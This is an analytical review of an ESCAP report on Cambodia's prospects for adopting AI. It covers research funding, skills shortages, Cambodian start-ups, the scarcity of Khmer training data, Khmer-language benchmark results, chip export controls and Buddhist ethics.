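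The report uses the term "capability compression" for the way AI lets small teams do more. A few programmers with AI assistants can build what once took a department, and an analyst can make predictive models that used to require a doctorate in statistics. A country with few specialists should benefit more from this than a country with many. As evidence, the report cites fast-growing developer communities in India, Brazil and Nigeria. Their growth shows that more people are programming, but it doesn't measure how much more each of them can do.

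Business leaders consulted for the report said their new data scientists could carry out a clearly defined task but struggled when nobody had yet defined the problem. One leader estimated that recruits needed six months to a year of mentoring to overcome this. The AI tools of 2025 were most helpful with clearly defined tasks, which these recruits could already do.

The last reason is that standards, regulations and business models are not yet settled, so a latecomer can choose its role. The authors suggest labelling data for specialised industrial uses, developing rules for safe AI, or adapting open-source models for public services in developing countries. KHQR is a counterexample, because payment codes were already common in China when Cambodia adopted a national one, so the central bank could copy what worked. In an unsettled field, a small country risks training people for jobs that soon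 disappear. Data labelling looks like the riskiest of these suggestions, because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it.

### The AI of 2025 and of late 2026

ESCAP wrote in 2025 that generative AI lacks "commonsense reasoning" and that its intelligence comes from matching statistical patterns, without understanding. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, regularly completed programming tasks that would take a skilled programmer a full day. An AI system that can prove a theorem may still lack common sense and give bad advice about a cashew tree, but a minister who relied on the report's description would badly underestimate what AI can do.

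This progress greatly strengthens the argument about small teams, because five Cambodian programmers could attempt much more at the end of 2026 than when the authors were writing. AI has also become useful in more kinds of work, which supports the general-purpose argument. A capable agent may also help with the undefined problems that troubled the new data scientists.

Adapting general AI models for local use is a weaker basis for a business than it was, because the models now need less adjustment. Somebody still has to check their answers against Cambodian conditions, and local data may prove more valuable for testing AI than for training it. Cambodia has less hope than before of finding an opening near the front of the field, because the leading companies now use AI to do a growing share of their own research, but its prospects as a user of AI are much better.

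### Ten fields of use

The report identifies ten fields in which Cambodia could apply AI. Eight are the missions in MISTI's *Cambodia National Research Agenda 2025*, and the other two are small firms and public services.

| Field | Goal | Example of a proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Local food | Produce 70 per cent of the food eaten in Cambodia | Recognising pests and diseases from photographs |
| Reliable energy | Generate 90 per cent of energy locally | Forecasting solar power |
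| Education | Meet international standards | Lessons that adjust to each pupil |
| Electronic and mechanical parts | Export 70 per cent of the parts made in Cambodia | Finding defects with cameras |
| Cloud services | Match the rest of ASEAN | Offering Khmer-language AI tools to companies |
| Electricity and drinking water | Reliable supply for everyone | Detecting leaks |
| Carbon neutrality | Become a carbon-neutral country | Spotting illegal logging in satellite images |
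| Digital health | Access for everyone | Helping doctors to read X-rays |
| Small firms | Higher productivity | Automating accounts and marketing |
| Public services | Faster and cheaper services | Answering questions by chatbot |

The science ministry chose the missions in its 2022 research agenda, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, because they mattered to Cambodia. The report then suggests ways AI could help with each one, and its executive summary calls the ten fields the "most promising pathways" for AI. It does not compare them by cost or likely benefit, so a minister could not use it to decide which projects to fund first.

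In several fields, the main obstacle has little to do with AI. According to a 2022 report by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, cited in the 2026 report, 30 per cent of rural Cambodians lacked even basic access to drinking water, compared with 6 per cent in towns. Using AI to improve leak detection would help only people who already have piped water. In education, only 4.6 per cent of primary pupils used the internet for learning in 2022, so lessons that adjust to each pupil would at first reach very few. Public services and small firms look easier, because an office or shop with a phone can start with existing tools.

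### Cashews, power lines and antibiotics

ChivCheat, a Cambodian start-up founded in February 2024, is developing a chatbot for cashew farmers, who often lose part of their crop to pests and disease. A farmer sends a photograph, a voice message or a written question in Khmer through the messaging app Telegram. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini model to work out what is wrong with the tree and replies with advice on treatment.

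ChivCheat is the most similar of the three to KHQR. Most cashew farmers can't easily reach an agricultural adviser, and training enough advisers would take many years. If the chatbot gives good advice, Cambodia can skip much of that stage, although farmers still need a phone signal and a shop that sells the right treatment.

ESCAP cites ChivCheat to show that farmers can get instant diagnoses by phone. Its description of the company mostly covers what the company is building and hopes to achieve, and leaves out the number of users, the share of correct diagnoses and any change in yields. For a cheap first test, agronomists could examine a few hundred trees in person, and the company could compare their diagnoses with the chatbot's. Different mistakes would be worth counting separately, because a farmer who sprays against a fungus when the tree lacks nutrients wastes some money, but one who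 misses a spreading disease could lose the orchard.

VP.Start Technology has produced more, but most of it is not AI. Since 2014 it has made devices and software that control medium-voltage power lines, mainly for the state utility, Electricité du Cambodge. The devices report the condition of the line to a control room. If a tree brings down a wire, operators can locate the fault, cut off that section and restore power to the rest without first sending a crew along the whole line. VP.Start fits its devices to existing equipment, which is much cheaper than replacing the grid.

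The report says this significantly reduces outages and running costs but gives no figures. The utility could probably produce some by comparing similar lines with and without the devices. In early 2025 VP.Start was still exploring how to use AI to forecast demand and predict which parts of the network might fail. It could consider this because it already had devices in place to collect the data. This is a good example of ordinary catching up, because a mostly Cambodian team first learned to make hardware and control software and was then ready to try prediction. In the report, the company says its problems were getting outside finance and finding people with advanced training.

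The third project, CAMPRA, helps doctors choose antibiotics. Calmette Hospital in Phnom Penh, the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology and French researchers developed it. When a patient has a serious infection, a laboratory usually needs a few days to grow the bacteria and find out which drugs kill them. Doctors cannot wait that long, so they often prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria but encourages resistance. CAMPRA uses models trained on Calmette's data to estimate how likely the bacteria are to resist each drug. A doctor who trusts the estimate may be able to choose a narrower antibiotic.

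This is the best case for local adaptation, because patterns of resistance differ between countries and a foreign model would not reflect Cambodia's. The developers can test the tool without risk to patients by running it on recent cases with known laboratory results. For example, about one in five of the infections it gives a 20 per cent chance of resistance should be resistant. After that, a trial would have to show whether doctors who use CAMPRA prescribe better and whether their patients do at least as well. The report includes neither kind of result. The two sources it lists for the project are a survey of what the public knows about antibiotics and a World Health Organization article on young innovators.

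CAMPRA may not work as well outside Calmette. Large city hospitals tend to see more resistant infections than rural clinics, so the tool could overestimate resistance in the countryside and steer doctors towards the drugs it is meant to help them avoid. Cambodia also still needs to build laboratories, because the tool is trained on their results and will need new results as resistance changes.

The other Cambodian examples also mix what companies have done with what they hope to do. Boost Capital, whose chatbot takes loan applications, has given financial lessons to more than 50,000 students, but the report does not cover what the students learned or whether borrowers repaid their loans. AI Farm Robotics wants to automate 750,000 small factories. Cambodia's 2022 economic census counted roughly that many businesses in total, including shops and market stalls.

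### Research money

Against this potential the authors set their five weaknesses, in money, skills, data, governance and the links between research and business. Money is the easiest to measure. Research spending was 0.09 per cent of GDP in 2022, while the government's target for all investment in science, technology and innovation is 1 per cent by 2030. If *g* is the yearly growth of that share over the eight years, then:

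0.09 × (1 + *g*)⁸ = 1, so *g* = (1 ÷ 0.09)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 0.35

The share would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year. Actual spending would have to grow faster, because the economy is growing too. If GDP grew by 7 per cent a year, Cambodia's average over the past two decades, spending would have to rise by about 45 per cent a year after inflation. If the share was still 0.09 per cent in 2026, it would have to grow by about 83 per cent a year from then on.

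Thailand raised its research spending from roughly 0.25 per cent of GDP in 2009 to 1 per cent in 2017, or about 19 per cent a year, and companies paid for most of the increase. Cambodian companies finance only 19.4 per cent of the country's research, compared with an ASEAN average of about 43.8 per cent, and their spending is less than 0.02 per cent of GDP. The Cambodian state has set itself a minimum of half of the 2030 target. If it paid exactly half and companies paid the rest, companies would have to spend almost 29 times as much relative to GDP. Cambodia is very unlikely to reach the target by 2030, although these figures somewhat overstate the difficulty because the target covers investment in innovation, which is a broader category than research.

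Supporters of leapfrogging could fairly answer that people can use AI without doing research, just as traders did no research before accepting KHQR. According to the report, many innovations, such as a new way of delivering a service, involve no formal research. But testing ChivCheat's diagnoses or updating CAMPRA for rural clinics is research, and foreign companies have little reason to pay for it. With so little money for research, Cambodia can adopt AI faster than it can test whether it works.

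The National Research Fund, which ESCAP's report calls both established and proposed, now exists. The Royal Government of Cambodia's *Sub decree no 267 on the establishment of the national research foundation* (2025) took effect on 30 December 2025, so the government did establish it that year. The sub-decree created the National Research Foundation as a public trust, in which trustees manage money for a public purpose. Officials and journalists seem to use "foundation" and "fund" for the same initiative. According to Chhem's *Cambodia Establishes Research Foundation To Boost Innovation and Research*, the science ministry has strategic oversight of the foundation, which will raise money in Cambodia and abroad and support applied research.

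A legal basis does not guarantee a large budget or good projects. AKP's *Cambodia Advances National Research Funding Mechanisms to Strengthen Innovation Ecosystem* reports that the fund will support both public and private research institutions. Canada is also paying the Cambodia Development Resource Institute, a policy research centre, to give the foundation three years of technical help. The help is partly meant to make researchers and institutions better able to use funding, so the people involved evidently do not expect money alone to be enough.

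Foreign support may become harder to find. Kiripost's *LDC Graduation Drives Calls to Strengthen Research Capacity and Funding* links the calls for a new funding model to changes among donors and to Cambodia leaving the group of least developed countries in 2029. If donors leave before the fund is working properly, total research spending could fall even if the government contributes more.

### Researchers and other skilled people

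Cambodia has 30 researchers per million people, compared with 1,863 in Thailand, 7,917 in Singapore and an ASEAN average of about 1,240. With a population of about 17 million, Cambodia therefore has roughly 500 researchers across all subjects. At the ASEAN average, it would have about 21,000. Singapore pulls the average up, so Thailand is a fairer comparison, but even Thailand has 62 times as many researchers per person. The report gives no date for the Cambodian figure, which probably comes from 2015. The number may well have risen since then, but it would have to be more than 40 times higher to reach the average.

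Such a shortage takes a long time to correct, because universities need people with doctorates to train more of them. The Royal University of Phnom Penh relies on outstanding master's graduates, who teach alongside senior staff, and on private-sector engineers, who teach part-time. The authors call this an interim solution. It can produce capable programmers, but it will not quickly produce people who can design a clinical trial for a tool like CAMPRA.

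Using AI takes much less training, although here too Cambodia starts from a low level. Only about a third of the population has basic digital skills, by one estimate in ESCAP's report. The country also came 111th out of 116 in a 2025 index of English proficiency published by the language school EF, which is a handicap because most AI tools and manuals are in English. (The index relies on people who choose to take an online test, so the exact rank means little.)

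AI itself could reduce some of these obstacles. A chatbot that understands spoken Khmer is useful to someone who cannot type well or read English, and a student with a good AI tutor depends less on finding a qualified lecturer. This may be the best argument for leapfrogging, and the advances of 2026 have strengthened it. The argument is weaker for work that requires judgement. Someone in the health ministry still has to decide whether a diagnostic tool is safe, and must know enough to disagree with the company selling it.

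### From research to business

The report uses the common phrase "valley of death" for the gap between promising research and a product that people can buy. A university team's grant to build a prototype may end before the prototype is reliable, and investors want to see paying customers before they put money in. Cambodia has few sources of money for this period. The Techo Startup Center, under the finance ministry, typically gives seed grants of 5,000 to 10,000 dollars, which is enough to try out an app but not to test a medical device.

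The National Incubation Center at the Royal University of Phnom Penh, which opened in March 2024, offers office space, workshops, mentors and some seed money. South Korea's aid agency paid about 7.9 million dollars for the project. The centre had reportedly given start-ups just over 310,000 dollars, about 4 per cent of that sum. Buildings and training are a reasonable use of aid, and the centre's success will depend on follow-on funding, according to the report. The number of start-ups still in business a few years after leaving the centre would be a more useful measure.

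New companies also need customers. Cambodia has a few large firms and many tiny ones, with little in between. Large firms often prefer to import their technology, and most small ones cannot pay for custom work. VP.Start avoided this problem because the state utility was a customer. Public bodies could buy from other new companies too, which might help more than another incubator.

Officials were still trying to strengthen these links in 2026. Vietstock's *MISTI pushes stronger research-industry links to drive growth* (2026) describes an early April workshop on technology transfer for about 100 people from government, universities and business. Participants heard that scientific investment needed to follow the eight research missions more closely. In June, the education minister, Hang Chuon Naron, called for closer cooperation between universities, industry and government, according to AKP's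 *DPM Hang Chuon Naron Highlights Importance of Stronger Academia-Industry-Government Collaboration* (2026).

The 2026 report cites Cambodia's small number of AI patents as evidence of weak links. But patents are a poor measure of leapfrogging, because a company that adapts an existing model for cashew farmers may do something very useful without inventing anything patentable. A better measure would be how many Cambodian firms pay for locally developed AI and how many renew their contracts.

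### Two ways to measure readiness

UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about money and skills. UNESCO worked with the telecommunications ministry and the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology. They found that research spending was low, many schools lacked digital equipment, curricula needed updating and the demand for advanced AI talent was critical. They also found positive signs, including more AI publications and nearly universal access to electricity.

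The assessment identified some promising pilot projects but found too little data to judge the economic side of AI thoroughly. The lack of data is a serious gap in the case for leapfrogging, because confirming a jump in productivity requires measuring it before and after. The telecommunications ministry was also assessing a field for which it is largely responsible. UNESCO's assistant director-general and the telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, signed separate forewords with the same text, including a line about the pleasure of working with the Government of Cambodia.

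The Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores most of the world's governments on their ability to use AI, mainly from existing statistics and documents. This makes it easy to compare Cambodia with its neighbours, which UNESCO's assessment is not designed to do. But governments can improve their scores by publishing a national AI strategy, so Cambodia's score may well rise when it adopts one, even if nothing has changed in its clinics or factories. UNESCO's findings are more useful for deciding what to fix. Neither the index nor the assessment can establish whether Cambodia has skipped a stage of development, because both measure preparation.

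### Automation and garment workers

The government hopes to skip stages of development, but automation could take away the stage Cambodia now depends on, garment manufacturing. Many Asian countries began with garments and moved on to electronics and machinery. ESCAP cites a 2016 study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), which estimated that 88 per cent of workers in Cambodia's textile, clothing and footwear industry were at high risk from automation.

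The ILO researchers, Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh, took estimates of how easily machines could do each occupation and applied them to workforce surveys. Two Oxford academics, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had made the estimates for jobs in the United States. An occupation counted as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70 per cent. Most Cambodian garment workers operate sewing machines, so the probability for that one occupation largely determined the industry's result. The 88 per cent figure describes what machines might be able to do within a decade or two, not how many workers will lose their jobs.

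Employment has grown since then. Cambodia's exporting garment and footwear factories had roughly 600,000 workers in 2016. By the mid-2020s the industry employed about 900,000, though that figure includes workers who make bags and other travel goods. Sewing is hard to automate because cloth stretches, folds and slips, and a robot that can handle it has to compete with workers whose minimum wage was 210 dollars a month in 2026. According to the authors, factories would also need a lot of capital, and Cambodia's electricity is expensive.

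Later ILO studies, published in 2023 and 2025, found that clerical jobs were the most exposed to generative AI, which can write and analyse. They do not refute the 2016 estimate, because that was mainly about machines replacing manual work. But they suggest that bank clerks and office assistants in Phnom Penh may notice the effects of AI before most sewing-machine operators do.

Garment workers, most of whom are women, still have reason to worry. As AI improves, robots get better at handling soft materials, and factories can already automate cutting, inspection and packing while people continue to sew. Hiring and promotion software could also disadvantage women if companies train it on past decisions. Total employment is a poor early warning, because a rise in orders can hide a fall in the number of workers needed for each garment. The labour ministry could track the number of workers per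 million dollars of exports, adjusted for prices, and begin retraining people when that number starts to fall quickly.

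## Dependence on foreign data, chips and models

ESCAP's report warns of "informational dependency", in which Cambodia could rely too heavily on foreign knowledge systems that may not suit its needs. A farmer might get advice based on Indian orchards, or a student a foreign account of Cambodian history. The report links this risk to the shortage of Khmer text, both in Cambodia and in AI training data. More Khmer text would improve the answers, but a chatbot that writes perfect Khmer can still take most of its facts and opinions from English text, and people may trust it more because it is fluent.

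The report calls for a "sovereign" AI ecosystem in Cambodia, and Hun Manet spoke of "digital sovereignty" in Shanghai in July 2026, according to AKP. Neither phrase distinguishes between control over data, computing power and models, though a country can have one without the others. A hospital in Phnom Penh could keep its X-rays on its own computers and analyse them there with a model downloaded from China. It would control the data and the computers, but it couldn't find out what the Chinese company trained the model on. Hun Manet also called for wider access to the most advanced models and to computing power, which is useful but can be withdrawn by a supplier.

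### Why AI works less well in Khmer

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict better. If very few of the documents are in Khmer, very few of the adjustments concern Khmer grammar or facts recorded only in Khmer. Models can learn a lot from documents in other languages and use it in Khmer, such as how photosynthesis works, but they can't learn the rhyme schemes of Khmer verse this way.

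AI models also process Khmer less efficiently than English. Software divides text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments, and gives the most frequent strings their own tokens. Common English words usually become one token each, while Khmer words tend to break into several. Because companies charge by the token and a model can handle only a limited number at once, the same document costs more to process in Khmer and takes up more of that limit. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepSEA* that the software behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro splits Khmer, Lao and Burmese into fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5 does. For Lao, the most extreme case, GPT-5 needed almost seven times as many tokens as for English, and Gemini 3 Pro needed 2.3 times as many. AI companies can therefore reduce this handicap without any new Khmer text, but Cambodia depends on them to do it.

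Developers also have few tests in Khmer. A company that doesn't measure its model's errors in a language may not notice when a new version makes more of them. Many developers use a second AI model to grade long answers, but a model that is weak in Khmer may also grade Khmer answers poorly.

### How little Khmer text there is

According to the report, the FineWeb collection contains only about 2 GB of low-quality Khmer text, compared with 141.7 GB of Indonesian. The report says that much of the Khmer text consists of advertisements, but it doesn't explain how this was measured. Its footnote cites FineWeb2, which the company Hugging Face released in June 2025. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes how the developers took almost 100 snapshots of the web, identified the language of each page, removed duplicates and filtered out poor text, leaving 20 terabytes in more than 1,000 languages.

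The two figures give a ratio of about 1 to 71, but the gap may be larger in characters. Computers normally store a Khmer character in three bytes and an Indonesian letter in one, so 2 GB of uncompressed Khmer would hold about 670 million characters, against 141.7 billion in Indonesian, a ratio of more than 1 to 200. The gap would be narrower if the sizes are for compressed files, which the report does not specify.

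Population explains much of the difference. Indonesia has about 17 times as many people as Cambodia, so by the report's figures it has only about four times as much text per person. Even if Cambodians published as much per person as Indonesians, Khmer would still have only a small fraction as much text as Indonesian. Cambodia can't realistically close the gap in volume, and would do better to focus on quality and on subjects that foreign collections miss.

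FineWeb2 is also only one collection of training text. AI Singapore's *SEA-PILE v2* has 120 billion tokens of web text in nine languages, including Khmer, and the leading AI companies do not publish all their training data.

### Is the gap closing?

Han and colleagues at Google paid professional translators to put existing tests into Southeast Asian languages. The maths test has 250 school problems in each language. The reading test has 1,190 questions, and the model has to copy each answer from a passage. They grouped Khmer with seven other low-resource languages, which have little digital text.

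| Google model | Year | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, downloadable | 2024 | 93.2 | 71.4 | 85.2 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, downloadable | 2025 | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed | 2025 | 97.2 | 94.0 | 83.7 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, closed | 2026 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |

The gap in maths fell from 21.8 points to 12.4 between the two Gemma models. It was already small for Gemini in 2025. These averages probably understate the gap for Khmer, because the group includes Malay and Javanese, which use the Latin alphabet. Khmer, Lao and Burmese had the lowest scores in reading and summarising. But in maths, Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92 per cent in every language, so its Khmer score was less than seven points below its English score.

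Most of the models the researchers checked also often gave answers in Khmer that did not appear in the passage. Some were probably correct, because models tended to write Western digits where the passage had Khmer numerals. Google was testing its own models against competitors', although it has published the test for others to run.

A translated test can't measure what a model knows about Cambodia. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo et al., 2026) uses 50 questions that a native speaker wrote in Khmer, 27 of them on regional subjects such as Khmer history, literature and customs. Each of 19 models answered every question ten times. The score is an average of three measures, not a percentage of correct answers. The measures are how common an answer's wording is among reference answers, how much of its content those references support, and whether it includes the key facts.

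Gemini 4 Argon came first with 0.875. China's DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.725, the highest of the open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run because their trained parameters are public. The gap was larger for key facts alone, where Gemini scored 0.75 and DeepSeek 0.47. Four small models adapted for Southeast Asia scored between 0.28 and 0.35 overall, and the two from Singapore's SEA-LION project scored only 0.02 for key facts.

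The native speaker, one of the authors, also rated 240 answers without knowing which model wrote them. These ratings agreed with the scores in 97.4 per cent of comparisons between a leading model and a small one, but in only 59.8 per cent of comparisons between leading models, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The scores are therefore convincing evidence of a gap between large and small models, but weak evidence of how the leading models rank.

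Small models matter because a ministry that wants to keep its documents in the country can run them on modest equipment. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested small models with official telecommunications documents and 200 questions. The system searched more than 7,000 passages, chose three and gave them to a small downloadable model, which wrote the answer. The best search tool found the right document for 70 per cent of the questions, but the right passage for only 28.5 per cent. The best of the five models scored 0.38 out of 1 for factual correctness, and an older SEA-LION model scored 0.217.

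OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and its Khmer may be unreliable. But the search results do not depend on the grader, and a better model could not find an answer in a passage it never received. A ministry should probably improve its search before paying for a larger model.

The gap has nearly closed in some subjects for Cambodians who can use the best foreign services, but it remains wide for organisations that have to run small models themselves. For now, a ministry or company therefore often has to choose between good answers and independence from foreign providers.

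### Seven ways to obtain more Khmer data

The report lists seven ways to obtain more Khmer data and a drawback for each.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Collect text from existing websites | Uneven quality, formal language, few subjects and possible copyright problems |
| Scan books and documents | Software misreads Khmer, and correction by hand is slow and costly |
| Translate foreign texts by machine | Cultural nuance disappears and translation errors spread |
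| Collect everyday language from social media and recordings | Privacy concerns and a great deal of transcription |
| Ask volunteers to write or check text | Inconsistent results without quality control |
| Generate text with AI | Biased, poor or repetitive text unless native speakers select it |
| Obtain text from companies | Requires trust, contracts and reliable removal of personal details |

Machine translation and AI generation are the fastest ways to produce a large amount of Khmer text, but they could make informational dependency worse because the facts and opinions would still come from foreign documents or models.

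Quality is a problem too. Loem and colleagues had two downloadable models answer 15 questions in Khmer, removed unsuitable answers with automatic rules and checked a sample of the rest by hand. For the better model, Google's Gemma 4, 58 per cent of answers passed the rules and 52 per cent of those checked were valid:

0.58 × 0.52 ≈ 0.30

Only about 30 per cent of Gemma's original answers were therefore usable, and 2 per cent of those from Alibaba's Qwen3. On a different set of questions in Japanese, Gemma reached 68 per cent and Qwen3 38 per cent. Almost half of the Khmer text that passed Gemma's automatic checks was faulty, so native speakers would have to read all of it. The best closed models would probably do better, but their owners usually forbid customers to use the output to train competing models.

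Recording people in Cambodia produces authentically Cambodian data. Digital Divide Data's *Khmer ASR Cultural Dataset (V2)* (2026) contains 106.5 hours of speech about Cambodian culture, with matching text, for training speech recognition. Only eight people recorded it, averaging about 13 hours each. The recordings can teach a model a lot of vocabulary, but eight speakers can't represent the country's range of accents.

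Scanning looks like the best use of public money. The National Library and government archives hold texts that foreign companies don't have, and the state can settle the rights to many of them itself. AI has become better at reading scanned pages, so correcting the text may cost less than the report assumes. Cambodia could set some of this material aside for testing AI models. A few thousand carefully checked questions would be much cheaper to produce than a large collection of text, and foreign companies could use them to find mistakes in their models.

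### Sharing records through CamDX

A model that predicts disease outbreaks needs clinic records, and more Khmer text would not help it much. According to the report, many official records are not digital, and the digital ones often lack a common format. People at the consultations described a culture of "data hoarding". Some also worried that regulators might make intrusive demands for data, so the reluctance to share is sometimes reasonable.

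CamDX, the government's data exchange platform, solves part of the problem. It follows Estonia's X-Road system, in which each organisation keeps its own database, so there is no central database to steal. If a bank needs to confirm that a company is registered, for example, its server sends an encrypted request to the ministry that holds the record. The ministry's server checks that the bank has permission, then returns only the record it asked for.

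The report suggests CamDX could also support federated learning, which trains a model without collecting the data in one place. Each hospital would train a copy of the model on its own patients' data and send back only the changed parameters. A coordinator would then average the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.

CamDX could perhaps carry these messages, but hospitals would still need computers to train a model and a common way of recording diagnoses. The changed parameters can also reveal information about individual patients, so hospitals would need further safeguards as well as a data protection law, which Cambodia lacks.

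### Computing power and American chips

The science ministry's computing platform has about 360 virtual processor cores, 3 terabytes of memory and 200 terabytes of storage. One large modern server can provide as many cores. Graphics chips matter more for AI. Each of the ministry's servers can hold up to ten, and the available types are NVIDIA's A40, released in 2020, and K80, released in 2014. NVIDIA's current software no longer supports the K80. The report does not give the number of chips installed.

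Even one A40, an older chip, has enough memory to run the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The chip has 48 GB, and the model needs about 31 GB if each parameter takes one byte. The model scored 0.712 on the Khmer questions, almost as high as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ministry could therefore offer researchers one of the best open-weight models for Khmer on a chip it already has, although only a few people could use it at once.

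Training a model takes much more computing. A common estimate is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Further training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens, the size of SEA-PILE v2, would require about 5.8 × 10²¹ calculations. Ten A40 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take almost four months. A university could plan a project on that scale, but leading companies use many thousands of newer chips.

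Newer chips are difficult to buy. People consulted for the report who could not directly buy advanced chips blamed export controls and suppliers' compliance policies. The report does not name the rules, but the American ones are probably the most important because NVIDIA is an American company.

The United States imposed an arms embargo on Cambodia in December 2021, citing China's military influence, corruption and human rights abuses. In October 2023 it extended its controls on advanced AI chips to about 40 more countries, including Cambodia. Exporters then needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse for a country under an arms embargo. Broader controls announced in January 2025 would have kept Cambodia in the most restricted group, but the Trump administration dropped them that May, before they took effect.

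The United States lifted the arms embargo in November 2025. This should have ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence, but not the need for one, because Cambodia was also on a separate list of countries subject to national security controls. The US government often changes its chip rules, so a buyer would have to check the current ones before ordering. Some of the report's web sources were consulted about two weeks after the embargo ended, but its passage on chips doesn't mention the change. Suppliers may remain cautious, since a small Cambodian order may not justify the cost of the checks.

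Cambodian researchers can rent chips abroad, and many already depend on foreign partners or cloud services. The report calls those services expensive and recommends that Cambodia negotiate better terms and invest in national or regional infrastructure. Building more data centres would not help much on its own. The National Data Center, which Japan is supporting with a grant of up to $15.6 million, is mainly for storing government data, and private data centres in Phnom Penh may already struggle to find enough customers.

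### SEA-LION and the planned Cambodian model

SEA-LION is AI Singapore's family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers work with AI Forum Cambodia, a discussion and training group, to improve the models' Khmer. Although the project is regional, they build their recent models on foreign ones, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In November 2025 they also released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen.

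The benefit of this regional training seems to be shrinking. In the maths test by Han and colleagues, SEA-LION v3 scored 70.0 across the eight low-resource languages, while its base model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 61.2. The larger SEA-LION v4 scored 83.8, but its base model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 83.6. These results are not for Khmer alone, and the project also produces data and tests that Cambodia can use. Still, a ministry choosing a model should compare SEA-LION with the latest general models rather than assume a regional one will be better.

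Cambodia may also get its own model. In April 2025 its science and technology council signed an agreement with China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, on a roadmap for AI cooperation that covers data centres, cloud services, training, regulation and a Cambodian large language model. It is unclear how far work on the model had got by December 2026. Hul Seingheng of the science ministry spoke at a Shanghai conference three months after the agreement, but *Cambodia Calls for Innovation and Human-Centric AI Governance at Shanghai Conference* (Nika, 2025) mentions infrastructure, fellowships and joint research, and no Cambodian model.

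Cambodia is unlikely to train a useful model from Khmer text alone. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. By that rule, a billion tokens of Khmer would be enough for a model of 50 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the small models that did badly in the tests. The developers will almost certainly start from an existing multilingual model, which under this agreement would probably be Chinese.

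SEA-LION and a China-backed model would therefore be technically similar. The benefit to Cambodia would depend more on the terms of the agreement than on the model's name. Cambodia would gain most if it received the model's parameters, could run them on any computer and kept the rights to the Khmer data that the project collected. If the model ran only on a Chinese company's cloud, Cambodia would depend on that company for access to it.

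### Do open-weight models bring independence?

An organisation that chooses an open-weight model for Khmer still gives up some quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open-weight model that Loem and colleagues tested, scored below Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper closed models, but above two other closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Grok 4.3.

ChivCheat, the chatbot for cashew farmers, shows what a Cambodian company would gain and lose by switching from Google's Gemini to an open-weight model. Google could raise its prices or retire the version of Gemini that ChivCheat uses. If the company ran Google's open-weight Gemma on a computer in Phnom Penh, nobody could take the model away, and the company would not have to send farmers' photographs to Google. But it would have to pay for the computer even when no farmer was using the chatbot. The answers would probably be worse too, since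 Gemma 4 scored 0.40 for key facts in Khmer and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.75. The company would also still depend on a Google model, very likely running on an American chip.

A Chinese model would reduce the dependence on Google, but Chinese AI companies have to follow their government's rules on political content, and downloading a model does not remove what it learned under those rules. A history teacher in Cambodia would want to know how a Chinese model describes China's support for the Khmer Rouge, and how an American model describes the American bombing of Cambodia. The Khmer test includes a question about the meaning of *Angkar*, "the organisation", the Khmer Rouge leadership's name for itself. But the test's scoring rules check for expected words and facts, so they could easily miss a political slant.

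Cambodian developers can retrain an open-weight model to correct some of these answers, usually more freely than they could a closed model. They first have to find the errors, and they need Cambodian experts and test questions for that more than a new model. ChivCheat could start by saving farmers' questions, with their permission, and asking agronomists to write correct answers. It could then test every new model on the same questions and switch suppliers when another model is better or cheaper.

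## Buddhist ethics as a guide for AI

ESCAP's report draws on Theravada Buddhism, the form of Buddhism followed in Cambodia and most of mainland Southeast Asia, to address what people should use AI for and who is responsible when it does harm. About 97 per cent of Cambodians are Buddhists, and the constitution makes Buddhism the state religion. A programmer in Phnom Penh who has never read UNESCO's Recommendation probably learned the five precepts as a child, so Buddhist guidance may reach people whom international documents do not. AI developers consulted for the report said that few Cambodian companies consider AI ethics.

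### Suffering, intention and the five precepts

Buddhist teaching begins with *dukkha*, or suffering, which includes pain, loss and the frustration of wanting things to stay as they are. The Buddha traced suffering to craving and taught the Noble Eightfold Path as the way to end it. Ethics is part of that path because harmful acts come from states of mind. The *Itivuttaka*, a collection of short discourses from the Pali scriptures translated by Thanissaro, lists greed, aversion and delusion as the three roots of such acts.

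In Buddhism, karma (Sanskrit; *kamma* in Pali) means action, though many people use the word to mean fate. The intention (*cetanā*) behind a deed gives it its moral quality. Access to Insight's *Intentional action* quotes the best-known statement of this: "Intention, I tell you, is kamma." A surgeon's cut, meant to heal, therefore differs morally from the same cut made by an attacker to injure. The results of a deed come back to the person who did it, in this life or a later one.

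Conduct still matters even when intentions are good. In the *Mahākammavibhaṅgasutta* on Dhamma.gift, a wanderer claims that, according to the Buddha, only mental action is real. According to a note to the translation, this distorts the Buddha's teaching that mental action is the most blameworthy kind when people do wrong.

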